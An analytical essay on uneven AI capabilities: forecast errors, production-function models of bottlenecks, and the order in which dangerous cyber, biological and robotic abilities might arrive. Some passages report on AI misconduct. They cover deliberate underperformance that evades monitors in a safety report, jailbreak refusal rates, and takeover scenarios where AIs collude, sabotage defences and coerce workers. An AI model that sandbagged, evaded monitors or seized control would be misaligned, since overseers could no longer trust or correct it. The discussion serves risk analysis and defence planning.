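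*AI 2027* was somewhat too high on all four, as one would expect if it had the relative strengths of AI roughly right but the pace of progress slightly too fast. The survey's errors went in both directions. Its median was 7 points too high for coding, 20 too low for hacking and about 13 too low for computer use, while its forecasts for mathematics and machine-learning research were almost exactly right. *AI 2027* had an advantage on computer use, since OpenAI's Operator agent had already raised the best score from 24.5% to 38% by the time the scenario was published.

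Outside the benchmarks, the survey's median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which OpenAI did. Respondents also expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They underestimated both the chance of a higher risk rating and the growth in revenue, even though they had overestimated progress on a coding test.

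A forecaster can revise expectations for one ability without revising the rest, as Cotra did in early 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the software time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in a post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called this much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had by then solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. But Cotra left the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year at 10%, because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity.

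METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is closer to Cotra's first forecast than to the correction, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the correction was wrong. The same problem arises when comparing the figure with *AI 2027*, whose central trajectory has AI completing three-week software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026.

The forecasting error was much larger in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own from March 2025. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They passed that a year early and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

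Most groups expected too little from AI overall, so some of the error was shared. But correcting for overall speed would not have been enough, because raising all of the survey's forecasts to fix the hacking forecast would have made the coding forecast worse.

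## What changes when the slowest task sets the pace

Two scenarios can give AI the same average ability and still lead to very different economies. Suppose AI makes both drug design and clinical trials ten times as fast in one scenario, while in the other it makes design a hundred times as fast but does not speed up trials. Which scenario produces more new drugs depends on how far fast design can make up for slow trials. Economists study such questions with production functions, formulas for how much output a given mix of inputs yields.

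### Two tasks and one output

A common choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. For two equally important groups of tasks, it is:

Y = (0.5 × A₁ᵖ + 0.5 × A₂ᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and A₁ and A₂ are how much of each kind of task gets done. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace the other. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Design and trials are complements because a company needs both to sell a drug, while letters and emails are substitutes because a company can send more of one and fewer of the other. Fourati used the same formula to summarize capability profiles, but p was a matter of choice there, while here it depends on how easily one task can replace the other.

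With an elasticity of one half, p is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/A₁ + 0.5/A₂)

The same arithmetic applies to someone who spends half an hour on each of two tasks. If both become ten times as fast, the work takes six minutes instead of an hour, and output rises tenfold. If the first becomes a hundred times as fast and the second doesn't change, the work still takes 30 minutes and 18 seconds, so output rises only 1.98-fold. The geometric average of the two speedups is 10 in both cases, so a single capability level based on that average would be the same, even though output is about five times as high in the first case.

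With substitutes, the ranking reverses:

| Elasticity | Output if both tasks speed up tenfold | Output if one speeds up a hundredfold and the other not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Infinite | 10 | 50.5 |

Gaps this large are plausible. Toner expects that companies will be able to increase some AI abilities 100,000-fold while struggling to get others to work at all.

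The elasticity also determines how much further progress on each task raises output. In the uneven case with an elasticity of one half, making the fast task another hundred times faster raises output from 1.98 to 2.00, while doubling the speed of the slow task raises it to 3.92. So a scenario writer needs some view of how the tasks depend on each other to derive an outcome from a capability profile.

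### Weak links in economic growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI using an older idea, Baumol's cost disease: growth may be limited by what is essential but hard to improve, however good people or machines become at everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and calculate how much they matter. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by:

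(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. If cognitive work worth a third of GDP became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by a little under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by half with an elasticity of 0.5, and more than triple with an elasticity of 0.75. The result depends at least as much on the elasticity as on what AI can do. The calculation understates the gains because it leaves out anything that people freed from cognitive work could produce in other jobs.

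Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers, most of which find elasticities below 1. They also note that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers were easy to substitute for other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on them as they got cheaper. This is good evidence about computers that get better at the same tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that takes over new tasks, because taking over new tasks removes weak links.

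Historically, most productivity growth seems to have depended on machines taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth after 1950 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was that year. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms had automated and when. It also falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1, though that is still more than half of the growth.

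The simulations differ mainly in how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above where the current trend would put them. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. At that faster pace, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only if machines eventually do every essential task. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

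In the slower simulation, the futures with and without permanent weak links look almost identical for 75 years, so growth figures would be a poor way to tell which is happening. Tracking which tasks still need people would be more informative.

### Jobs in which every step has to work

A job can also depend on its weakest task. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that nobody wants a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call such work an O-ring job, after a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer named for the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If an AI agent has a 99.9% chance of success on each of nine steps and a 50% chance on the tenth, it finishes the job slightly less than half the time.

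This looks like a strong case for judging AI by its worst ability, but the result changes if people can take over the bad step. Coey describes a simple model in which an employer gives each task to whichever of the two, person or AI, does it better. The numbers below are invented to show how it works:

| Who does the work | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 80% | 90% | 58% |
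| Uneven AI | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Even AI | 58% | 58% | 58% | 20% |
| Person and uneven AI | 99% | 99% | 90% | 88% |
| Person and even AI | 80% | 80% | 90% | 58% |

Both AI systems succeed 20% of the time when working alone. The even one adds nothing to a team, because the person is better at every task, but the uneven one raises the team's success rate from 58% to 88%. Unevenness therefore helps when AI works with people, even though it is a handicap when AI works alone.

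Automation can also improve how well people do their remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on the others and does them better. A manager who no longer schedules meetings, for example, can prepare properly for a difficult negotiation. Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so firms may adopt no tools for a long time and then several at once.

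Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this depends partly on demand. If lawyers did only a tenth of the work on each case, each could handle up to ten times as many cases. If clients wanted only three times as many, firms would need 30% as many lawyers. Wages could still rise for those who stayed, particularly if AI took over the routine work and left the work needing the most expertise.

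This arrangement could also end abruptly once the last weak ability improves. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) describes a concern among leading economists that AI without weak spots would be a closer substitute for workers and so reduce the value of their skills. In the table, raising the uneven AI's third score from 20% to 95% would let it do the whole job 93% of the time, a higher rate than the team's.

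### Redrawing the work

Coey's model assumes that an employer can split a job into separate tasks, but many jobs don't divide so cleanly. If a person has to hand an AI three tasks together, and it does one of them badly, its strengths on the other two are wasted.

But firms can change how they divide the work. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could create one job that combines advising doctors with checking the AI, or it could split these tasks between two specialists. In the paper, AI can also change the boundaries between jobs without automating anything, by reducing how much context is lost when one worker hands a task to another. When interfaces become standardized, firms may reorganize in sudden steps.

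Handovers also matter in the model by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in which firms group neighbouring steps into "chains" that AI carries out without a person in between. Leaving a step to AI can make sense even if a person would do it better, because passing the work to the person and back has a cost. A small improvement in AI can therefore have a large effect. If AI becomes just good enough at the one step between two chains, the firm can join them and save both handovers.

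These models show that reorganization can get around a missing skill, but not how quickly firms reorganize. A scenario in which AI has uneven abilities in 2028 therefore also needs an assumption about whether offices will still divide work as they do now. If they do, the weakest ability will limit output much more than if firms have had years to adjust.

### Knowing where AI is weak

People can supply a missing skill only if they notice that it's missing, and the Boston Consulting Group consultants who did worse with GPT-4 than without it often didn't notice.

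*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares this problem to crossing a bridge. The pylons are facts the AI has learned, and the spans between them are questions it has to answer by guessing. Its guesses are less reliable on longer spans. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would trust the bridge based on the 5-metre average, but would usually be standing on a span that is too long.

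Making the AI larger adds pylons. Doubling their number shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scaling makes AI more reliable but no less uneven. Relative unevenness does stay the same, but every span is now under 6 metres, so this user can safely walk anywhere. For work with a fixed standard, general progress can eventually remove a bottleneck even if AI stays just as uneven.

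Before that point, knowing where AI is reliable is very useful, because users can give it the tasks it handles well and avoid the rest. Gans finds in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that AI does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organization relies on it most for the tasks it handles worst. He recommends that AI companies report results by type of task, so that buyers can weight them to match their own work. Buyers could do this with a capability profile but not with a single capability level.

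### Why one improvement can cause a jump

Output can stay almost flat for years while most abilities improve, then rise suddenly. In the two-task example, output rises from 1.98 to 100 when the slow task improves from 1 to 100, even though the other task made all its progress earlier.

Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", describes this pattern in his December 2025 essay *The Shape of AI*. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that a single technical or social problem often stalled the growth of electrical systems. Mollick's example is slide presentations. AI had been able to summarize a book for over a year, but it had to build slides by writing code, and they looked dull. When Google released a much better image generator, its NotebookLM application could draw each slide as a picture, and the results improved at once.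 This is one user's impression of one product, but it shows how an advance in image generation can make an existing writing ability more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol's jump on ARC-AGI-3 after OpenAI changed two settings fits the same pattern.

Output jumps most when AI removes the last bottleneck. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between them, and AI has made eight of them a hundred times as fast. Output is 4.8 times its original level. Speeding up the ninth task a hundredfold roughly doubles output, to 9.2 times the original level. An equally large advance on the tenth task then multiplies output by about eleven, to 100 times the original level.

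Mollick argues that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, as they did with maths, so an obvious weakness may be more likely to improve than an obscure one. But he expects each jump to expose further weaknesses, and some bottlenecks don't depend on what AI can do. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, trials would still need patients and time, and regulators would still have to review the results.

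The evidence that Mollick cites on medical reviews supports both sides of the argument. In two days, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are detailed summaries of medical studies. They estimated that this would normally take about 12 years of work. The AI could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but they prevented the researchers from fully automating the process. They would stop a company that wanted reviews with no people involved, but would hardly matter to one that could spare an expert to handle the exceptions.

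### When one success is enough

Some work needs only one good result. Coey gives the example of science in which people can easily check answers, such as a search for a proof or a material. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. The outcome depends on the AI's best attempt, and the 495 or so failures do little harm. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was work of this kind, since one correct proof was enough however many of its agents went wrong.

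By contrast, when one failure can do irreversible harm, an AI system's worst performance matters most, and better performance elsewhere doesn't compensate. A system that makes a disastrous mistake once in a thousand actions will almost certainly make one within 10,000 actions. Coey's example is a chatbot that brings on psychosis in a vulnerable user.

The same system can therefore look revolutionary in a mathematics department and unusable in a hospital, even when people in both agree about what it can do. Coey suggests that people who judge AI by its best results tend to see fast progress, because those results keep improving, while those who judge it by its worst see slow progress, because every model still makes basic mistakes. Coey warns that judging by the worst can be incautious, even though it may seem careful. By the time an uneven system's weakest ability matches people's, its strongest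 will have been far beyond theirs for some time.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker has to break only one link to damage a chain. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system, even if the AI was poor at everything else. A scenario in which AI is far better at coding than at other tasks could therefore combine modest economic growth with severe security problems. A writer who uses one capability level to determine both might miss this by assuming that AI too weak to change the economy much is also too weak to do much harm.

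### Bottlenecks in AI research

AI research has the greatest effect on the pace of progress in other domains, and it too consists of many tasks. METR says that when and how quickly AI research is automated will probably depend on progress in the last skills that AI acquires. *AI 2027* assumes that automated coders will help to build those skills, so the wait for them is short in its scenario.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticizes models that add up research effort into one number because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of 0.61. The paper also separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do,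 and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Tadepalli's formula allows for large gains before automation is complete. If AI could do unlimited amounts of 90% of research tasks, research output could rise about 370-fold. This includes a tenfold gain from the best case for reorganization, in which all human researchers move to the remaining 10% of tasks. But AI can approach the 370-fold limit only if it is efficient enough to do a huge amount of work on a fixed number of chips.

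Progress can keep accelerating without more chips or researchers only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Tadepalli measures each as a return, the number of times it doubles when total research effort doubles, and both returns have to exceed 1. (For capability, what doubles is the most research that people could do if AI handled its share of tasks without limit.) The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them. The slowest factor in AI research may therefore be the amount of AI labour that existing chips can supply, which a profile of skills wouldn't show.

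Experiments are another possible bottleneck, and Tadepalli's model leaves them out. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if computing power and research labour are complements, better software can speed up progress only until computing power runs short. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship between the two with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. One version of their model found strong substitutes, and the other found strong complements. Because progress depends so heavily on this relationship, a careful scenario set should include both possibilities. Coordination could also set the pace. In Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, research depends on whichever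 is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the ability to divide work among them and combine the results.

If AI helps with only some parts of research, progress may come in spurts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider two processes that a company needs to train a model. If both start out using the same amount of computing power and AI reduces the amount needed for only one, overall efficiency can at most double before progress stalls. This has the same form as the two-task example. They also distinguish narrow abilities, which improve AI research, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, so AI research might speed up greatly while most other work changed slowly.

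Evidence from inside OpenAI mostly supports the view that people can fill the gaps. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeed far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves finished models, and that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development". Yet its heaviest users run up coding-agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day, so partial automation is evidently worth paying for. The Rundown AI reports that, in OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had more computing power by then, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

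Filling the gaps this way makes research faster, but that doesn't mean research can keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. They published this estimate in September 2026, two months before METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, so the shortfall may already be smaller.

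## What changes when abilities arrive in a different order

In the two-task model, output ends up the same whichever task AI speeds up first. The order matters more for dangerous abilities, because harm that happens before a defence is ready may be permanent. Suppose AI passes human experts in five domains, in two invented futures:

| Domain | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking software | 2026 | 2029 |
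| Securing software | 2029 | 2026 |
| Designing pathogens | 2027 | 2030 |
| Detecting and countering pathogens | 2030 | 2027 |
| Robotics | 2030 | 2030 |

At the end of every year, AI has passed experts in the same number of domains in both futures, so a single level based on that count would be the same for both. But attackers lead defenders by three years in Future A and trail them by three years in Future B.

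A set of scenarios that gives AI a single capability level can still include safer and more dangerous futures if it scores security separately, as the Government Office for Science does. Security measures contain most harms in Slow Burn but struggle with many in Open Frontier, where AI is equally capable. But a security score doesn't show whether AI is better at attacking software than at securing it.

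### Attack before defence in cyberspace

If a scenario represents AI capability as a single level, AI helps attackers and defenders at the same pace, so the scenario predicts both more attacks and better protection. When abilities are tracked separately, the prediction depends on which side is ahead and for how long.

Attackers and defenders need much of the same ability because both have to find flaws in software. But defenders also have to fix each flaw and get everyone to install the fix. Suppose a fix takes 30 days to write and hospitals take another 90 to install it. If attackers and defenders get a flaw-finding AI on the same day, the hospitals are exposed for 120 days. If defenders get it six months earlier, the hospitals are safe about two months before attackers can find the flaw. If attackers get it six months earlier, the exposure lasts about ten months.

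AI can already find and exploit serious software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI tried to give defenders a head start by limiting advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then widening access for defenders. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around such training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, attackers can try more than once, and OpenAI controls access only to its own models.

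Toner argues that uneven progress makes early work on defence more important, because defensive abilities may lag unless people push them forward now. If all abilities improved together, people could reasonably wait for better AI before using it for cyberdefence, biodefence or safety research.

### Pathogens before countermeasures

AI may get better at designing pathogens before it gets better at stopping them, because design is mostly digital, while many countermeasures need factories, trials and installation. A scenario with a single capability level for science would show both improving at about the same time. Attackers also have to do physical work to turn a design into a working pathogen. If that stays difficult, defenders have more time than progress in design alone would suggest.

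In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimates how much several defences could reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Better air could cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people quickly that they need to quarantine could cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Measles is a demanding test, because each case infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity:

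| Defences in place | New infections per case |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Better air | 3.75 |
| Better air and rapid testing | 1.25 |
| Better air, rapid testing and immune boost | 0.83 |

An outbreak shrinks only when each case causes fewer than one new infection, so in this example all three defences have to be in place. Buterin estimates that together they reduce transmission by perhaps 10 to 20 times. At the low end, measles would still spread, with 1.5 infections per case. The calculation assumes that nearly everyone has the defences and that each one works as well in combination as it does alone.

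Some of these defences don't require better AI. Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps already exist, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for known dangerous sequences, although screening may miss designs unlike anything on their lists. Governments could therefore move closer to Future B by installing defences before AI becomes good at designing pathogens.

### Digital abilities before robots

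A scenario that gives AI a single high capability level implies that AI could run the physical economy without people. If digital abilities arrive long before robots, even AI that outthinks every expert needs people to repair data centres, run power stations and make chips. An AI that tried to take control would have to persuade, pay or threaten these workers, and some might refuse or raise the alarm.

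In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about a year before mass-produced robots. In the darker ending, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, when it has enough factories and robots to do without people. If it had done so in December 2027, nobody would have been left to maintain its computers. If robots took ten years to arrive instead of one, people would have much longer to notice a problem and respond.

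How long digital abilities stay ahead of the physical economy depends on which obstacles a writer takes seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes obstacles to AI progress, such as limited computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both are strong, AI and the physical economy improve together over decades. *AI 2027* mainly rejects the obstacles to AI progress, so digital abilities in its scenario run far ahead.

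Morris and colleagues suggest that AI that depends on people to fill gaps in its abilities may be less likely to escape human control than AI that is equally good at everything. But they also warn that an AI with superhuman coding skills and little common sense could cause accidents or help people who want to misuse it. Depending on people for physical tasks would do little to stop such an AI from carrying out a cyberattack, which requires no physical work.

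### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

Buterin's main objection is that the story's leading AI rapidly gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the story's own timeline includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings. These wouldn't guarantee that people won a biological war, but a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

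This depends on the leading AI not controlling all the forces that protect people physically, not being able to hack every defence at once, and not being able to persuade people to leave themselves undefended. Buterin expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers could use AI to find flaws before releasing their code. To resist persuasion, people could have their own AI check what they read and hear. If most people didn't adopt such tools in time, protecting politicians, officials and programmers might be enough.

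Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, sees no contradiction in the story. AIs from one American and one Chinese company develop almost all of its amazing new technologies, and those AIs are working together against human interests. They could fund many defensive projects while neglecting or sabotaging the ones that would stop them. Kokotajlo thinks even a trustworthy AI would probably lose if it were six months behind. But he agrees that real events would probably be messier than the AIs' clean victory in the story, and that slower progress would leave more room for defence.

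Whether six months is a large lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between leader and follower, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. A rival six months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month.

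Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on Kokotajlo's post, thought a six-month delay might be tolerable because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. He added that sabotage could expose the AI, because the company's staff could ask human experts for their 50 best defensive ideas and check whether the AI had left any out. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more doubtful that anyone would build defences in time, and asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

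Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree more about who would control technology than about what it could do. Buterin's defence requires at least one capable AI that the attacker doesn't control, and Kokotajlo expects none to exist by the time it would be needed. A scenario therefore has to specify who has each ability as well as when it arrives. Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write an alternative scenario and predicted that the hard part would be explaining who builds the defensive AI before the leading AI can interfere.

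### Separate thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies already track several dangerous abilities separately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers whose published policies include capability thresholds, levels at which a particular ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three categories, each with a High and a Critical threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarizes the requirements for High:

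| Category | What counts as High | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls and protection against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | Security controls, protection against misuse and, for some internal use, probably protection against misaligned AI |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Security controls |

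Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, has separate sections for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Manipulation isn't one of the three categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in places such as California and the European Union. A scenario in which persuasion develops ahead of other abilities would therefore test Google's main framework more directly than OpenAI's.

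OpenAI's models have reached these thresholds at different times. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's models were approaching High in biology in June 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in September it released Astra, its first model to reach Critical in that category. This doesn't prove that AI is better at hacking than at biology, because a High rating in one category isn't equivalent to a High rating in another.

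A company that wants to test its framework needs scenarios in which the thresholds are reached in different orders. If a model has to reach High before Critical in each of OpenAI's three categories, there are 90 possible orders for the six thresholds. A set of scenarios that uses one capability level tests only one of them. Testing all 90 is unnecessary, but a scenario in which AI self-improvement reaches High first would be useful. OpenAI requires only security controls at that threshold, so if automated research then quickly improved AI's hacking and biology abilities, the company might have little time to prepare protections against misuse.

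The events of August 2026 showed that a threshold in one domain can slow progress in others. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra then showed signs of reaching the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. The break-in and the signs from Astra both contributed to these delays, so the threshold alone doesn't explain them. Because the models were general-purpose, the delays also held back work unrelated to hacking. Scenario writers who use a separate track for each domain should allow for such effects.

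OpenAI also had to work out part of its response as it went. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company's 2025 revision did not yet specify what to do when a model reached Critical. A scenario in which cybersecurity got ahead of the other categories could have exposed that gap before Astra did.

### Warning signs and AGI dates

People tend to notice the abilities they encounter every day. Someone who sees a robot drop a plate or a chatbot misunderstand a simple request may conclude that dangerous AI is far away, even if a similar model can break into well-protected computers. An average score can also hide a dangerous ability. If a system scores 4 out of 10 in each of ten domains and its hacking score jumps to 9, its average rises only from 4 to 4.5.

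The Michael Dukakis Institute reports that Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, compared with 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Astra crossed a new cybersecurity threshold for OpenAI, which someone watching only that index might not have expected. This shows that the overall score is no substitute for testing the dangerous ability directly. It doesn't show that Astra is better at hacking than Fable, because the threshold is OpenAI's and Fable is made by Anthropic.

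Morris and colleagues recommend watching which abilities are growing fastest, so that banks and power companies can strengthen their defences before AI becomes good at finding flaws in their software. But even direct tests can miss an ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. This isn't evidence that Astra hides abilities in normal use, but if a future model did, an ability could appear to lag when it was ahead.

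A date for AGI is an even weaker warning. In Futures A and B, AI passes experts in the last of the five domains in 2030, so someone who defines AGI as passing experts in all five would give the same date for both. If robotics took until 2040, that date would be ten years later, but AI could attack software or design pathogens just as early. Toner notes that many people have changed their definition of AGI from AI that can do everything a person can to AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks. The newer definition doesn't require robotics, but it still combines abilities that may arrive years apart. Toner prefers to ask how disruptive AI will become and how soon. That question is also vague, but a planner can make it more precise by asking when AI will be able to disable a power grid or help a novice make a pathogen.

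### If dangerous abilities arrive close together

The strong general factor in AI test scores is a reason to expect a more predictable order. If hacking, biological design and AI research all depended mainly on the same general ability, AI would reach the thresholds in order of difficulty. Biology could still reach High before cybersecurity, and cybersecurity reach Critical before biology, because the four thresholds would require different levels of that ability.

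The gaps could also be short. Epoch's capability index rose by about 1.2 points a month between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If two dangerous thresholds were six points apart and depended only on the general level, AI would reach them about five months apart at that rate. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would be about two and a half months.

Morris and colleagues give another reason to expect dangerous abilities to arrive together. Planning a biological attack or a complex cyberattack requires reasoning, technical knowledge and often coding, so they treat a rise in a model's general minimum level as a warning that dangerous strengths may follow. Astra fits this pattern, since OpenAI describes it as both its most capable broadly deployed model to date and its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. But one model from one company is weak evidence, and most studies of the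 general factor include few tests of dangerous abilities. Developers could also change the order in which abilities arrive by training heavily for one domain.

Installing air filters, testing vaccines and replacing old hospital software can take years, while AI might gain different dangerous abilities only months apart. In that case, planners would need to prepare for several dangers at once, and even a perfect prediction of their order would give them little extra time.

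## Why single-level stories persist

Most of these scenario writers know that AI progress is uneven. The British government calls it "jagged", and the appliedAI Institute collects separate scores for coding and computer use, but both sum up future capability in one score or one speed. The strong general factor in AI test scores is a good reason to do this, at least for tests that resemble the current ones. The other explanations are practical limits and mistakes.

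### Too many combinations

The OECD scores nine abilities from 1 to 5. If each score could vary freely, there would be 5⁹, or 1,953,125, possible profiles, and nobody could write a scenario for each.

Morphological analysis reduces the number of combinations to consider. An analyst lists the uncertain factors and the possible outcomes of each, compares the outcomes two at a time, and removes every combination containing a pair that couldn't occur together. In 2023, the Government Office for Science used this method to cut 32 combinations of five factors to 13, from which experts chose the final five scenarios. Those 32 combinations contain only 40 different pairs, and each pair appears in 8 combinations, so ruling out one pair can remove up to eight.

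The method saves more work in larger sets. The OECD's nine scores would need 900 comparisons instead of nearly two million. Each crossed-out pair would remove 78,125 profiles, so a mistake would have a large effect. The British team removed both incoherent and implausible combinations, but only the incoherent ones are safe to discard, because they contradict themselves. An implausible combination may just look strange, as uneven AI often does. In 2025 an analyst might well have crossed out an AI that solves a longstanding problem in mathematics but can't finish the first level of a simple game. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol fit that description in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3.

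Checking outcomes in pairs can also miss a conflict that appears only when three are combined. Fast AI progress is possible with scarce chips if software becomes more efficient, or without more efficient software if chips are plentiful. It is hard to see how it could happen with scarce chips and no gains in efficiency.

The British exercise, however, excluded uneven futures before the analysis began. It treated capability as a single factor among five, so no combination could include strong software and weak robots. Splitting capability into software, science and robotics would have made seven factors and 128 combinations, still a manageable number to narrow down.

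The figure of almost two million also exaggerates the difficulty. Apart from Superintelligence, which goes off the top of the scale, every OECD profile keeps its highest and lowest scores within two points of each other. Only 58,025 profiles, about 3% of the total, meet that limit. That is still far too many to write up, so a set has to be small. But its scenarios don't have to rank in the same order on every ability. Officials can read five scenarios whose order changes from one ability to another as quickly as five whose order doesn't, although the writers have to work harder to explain why one ability fell behind.

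### Plots and people

A story is easier to follow when it treats AI capability as a single level. *AI 2027* shows several abilities on its dashboard, but its plot follows one sequence of stages from superhuman coder to superintelligence. Readers know how far the AI has come and which stage is next, and the suspense comes from whether people will keep control of it.

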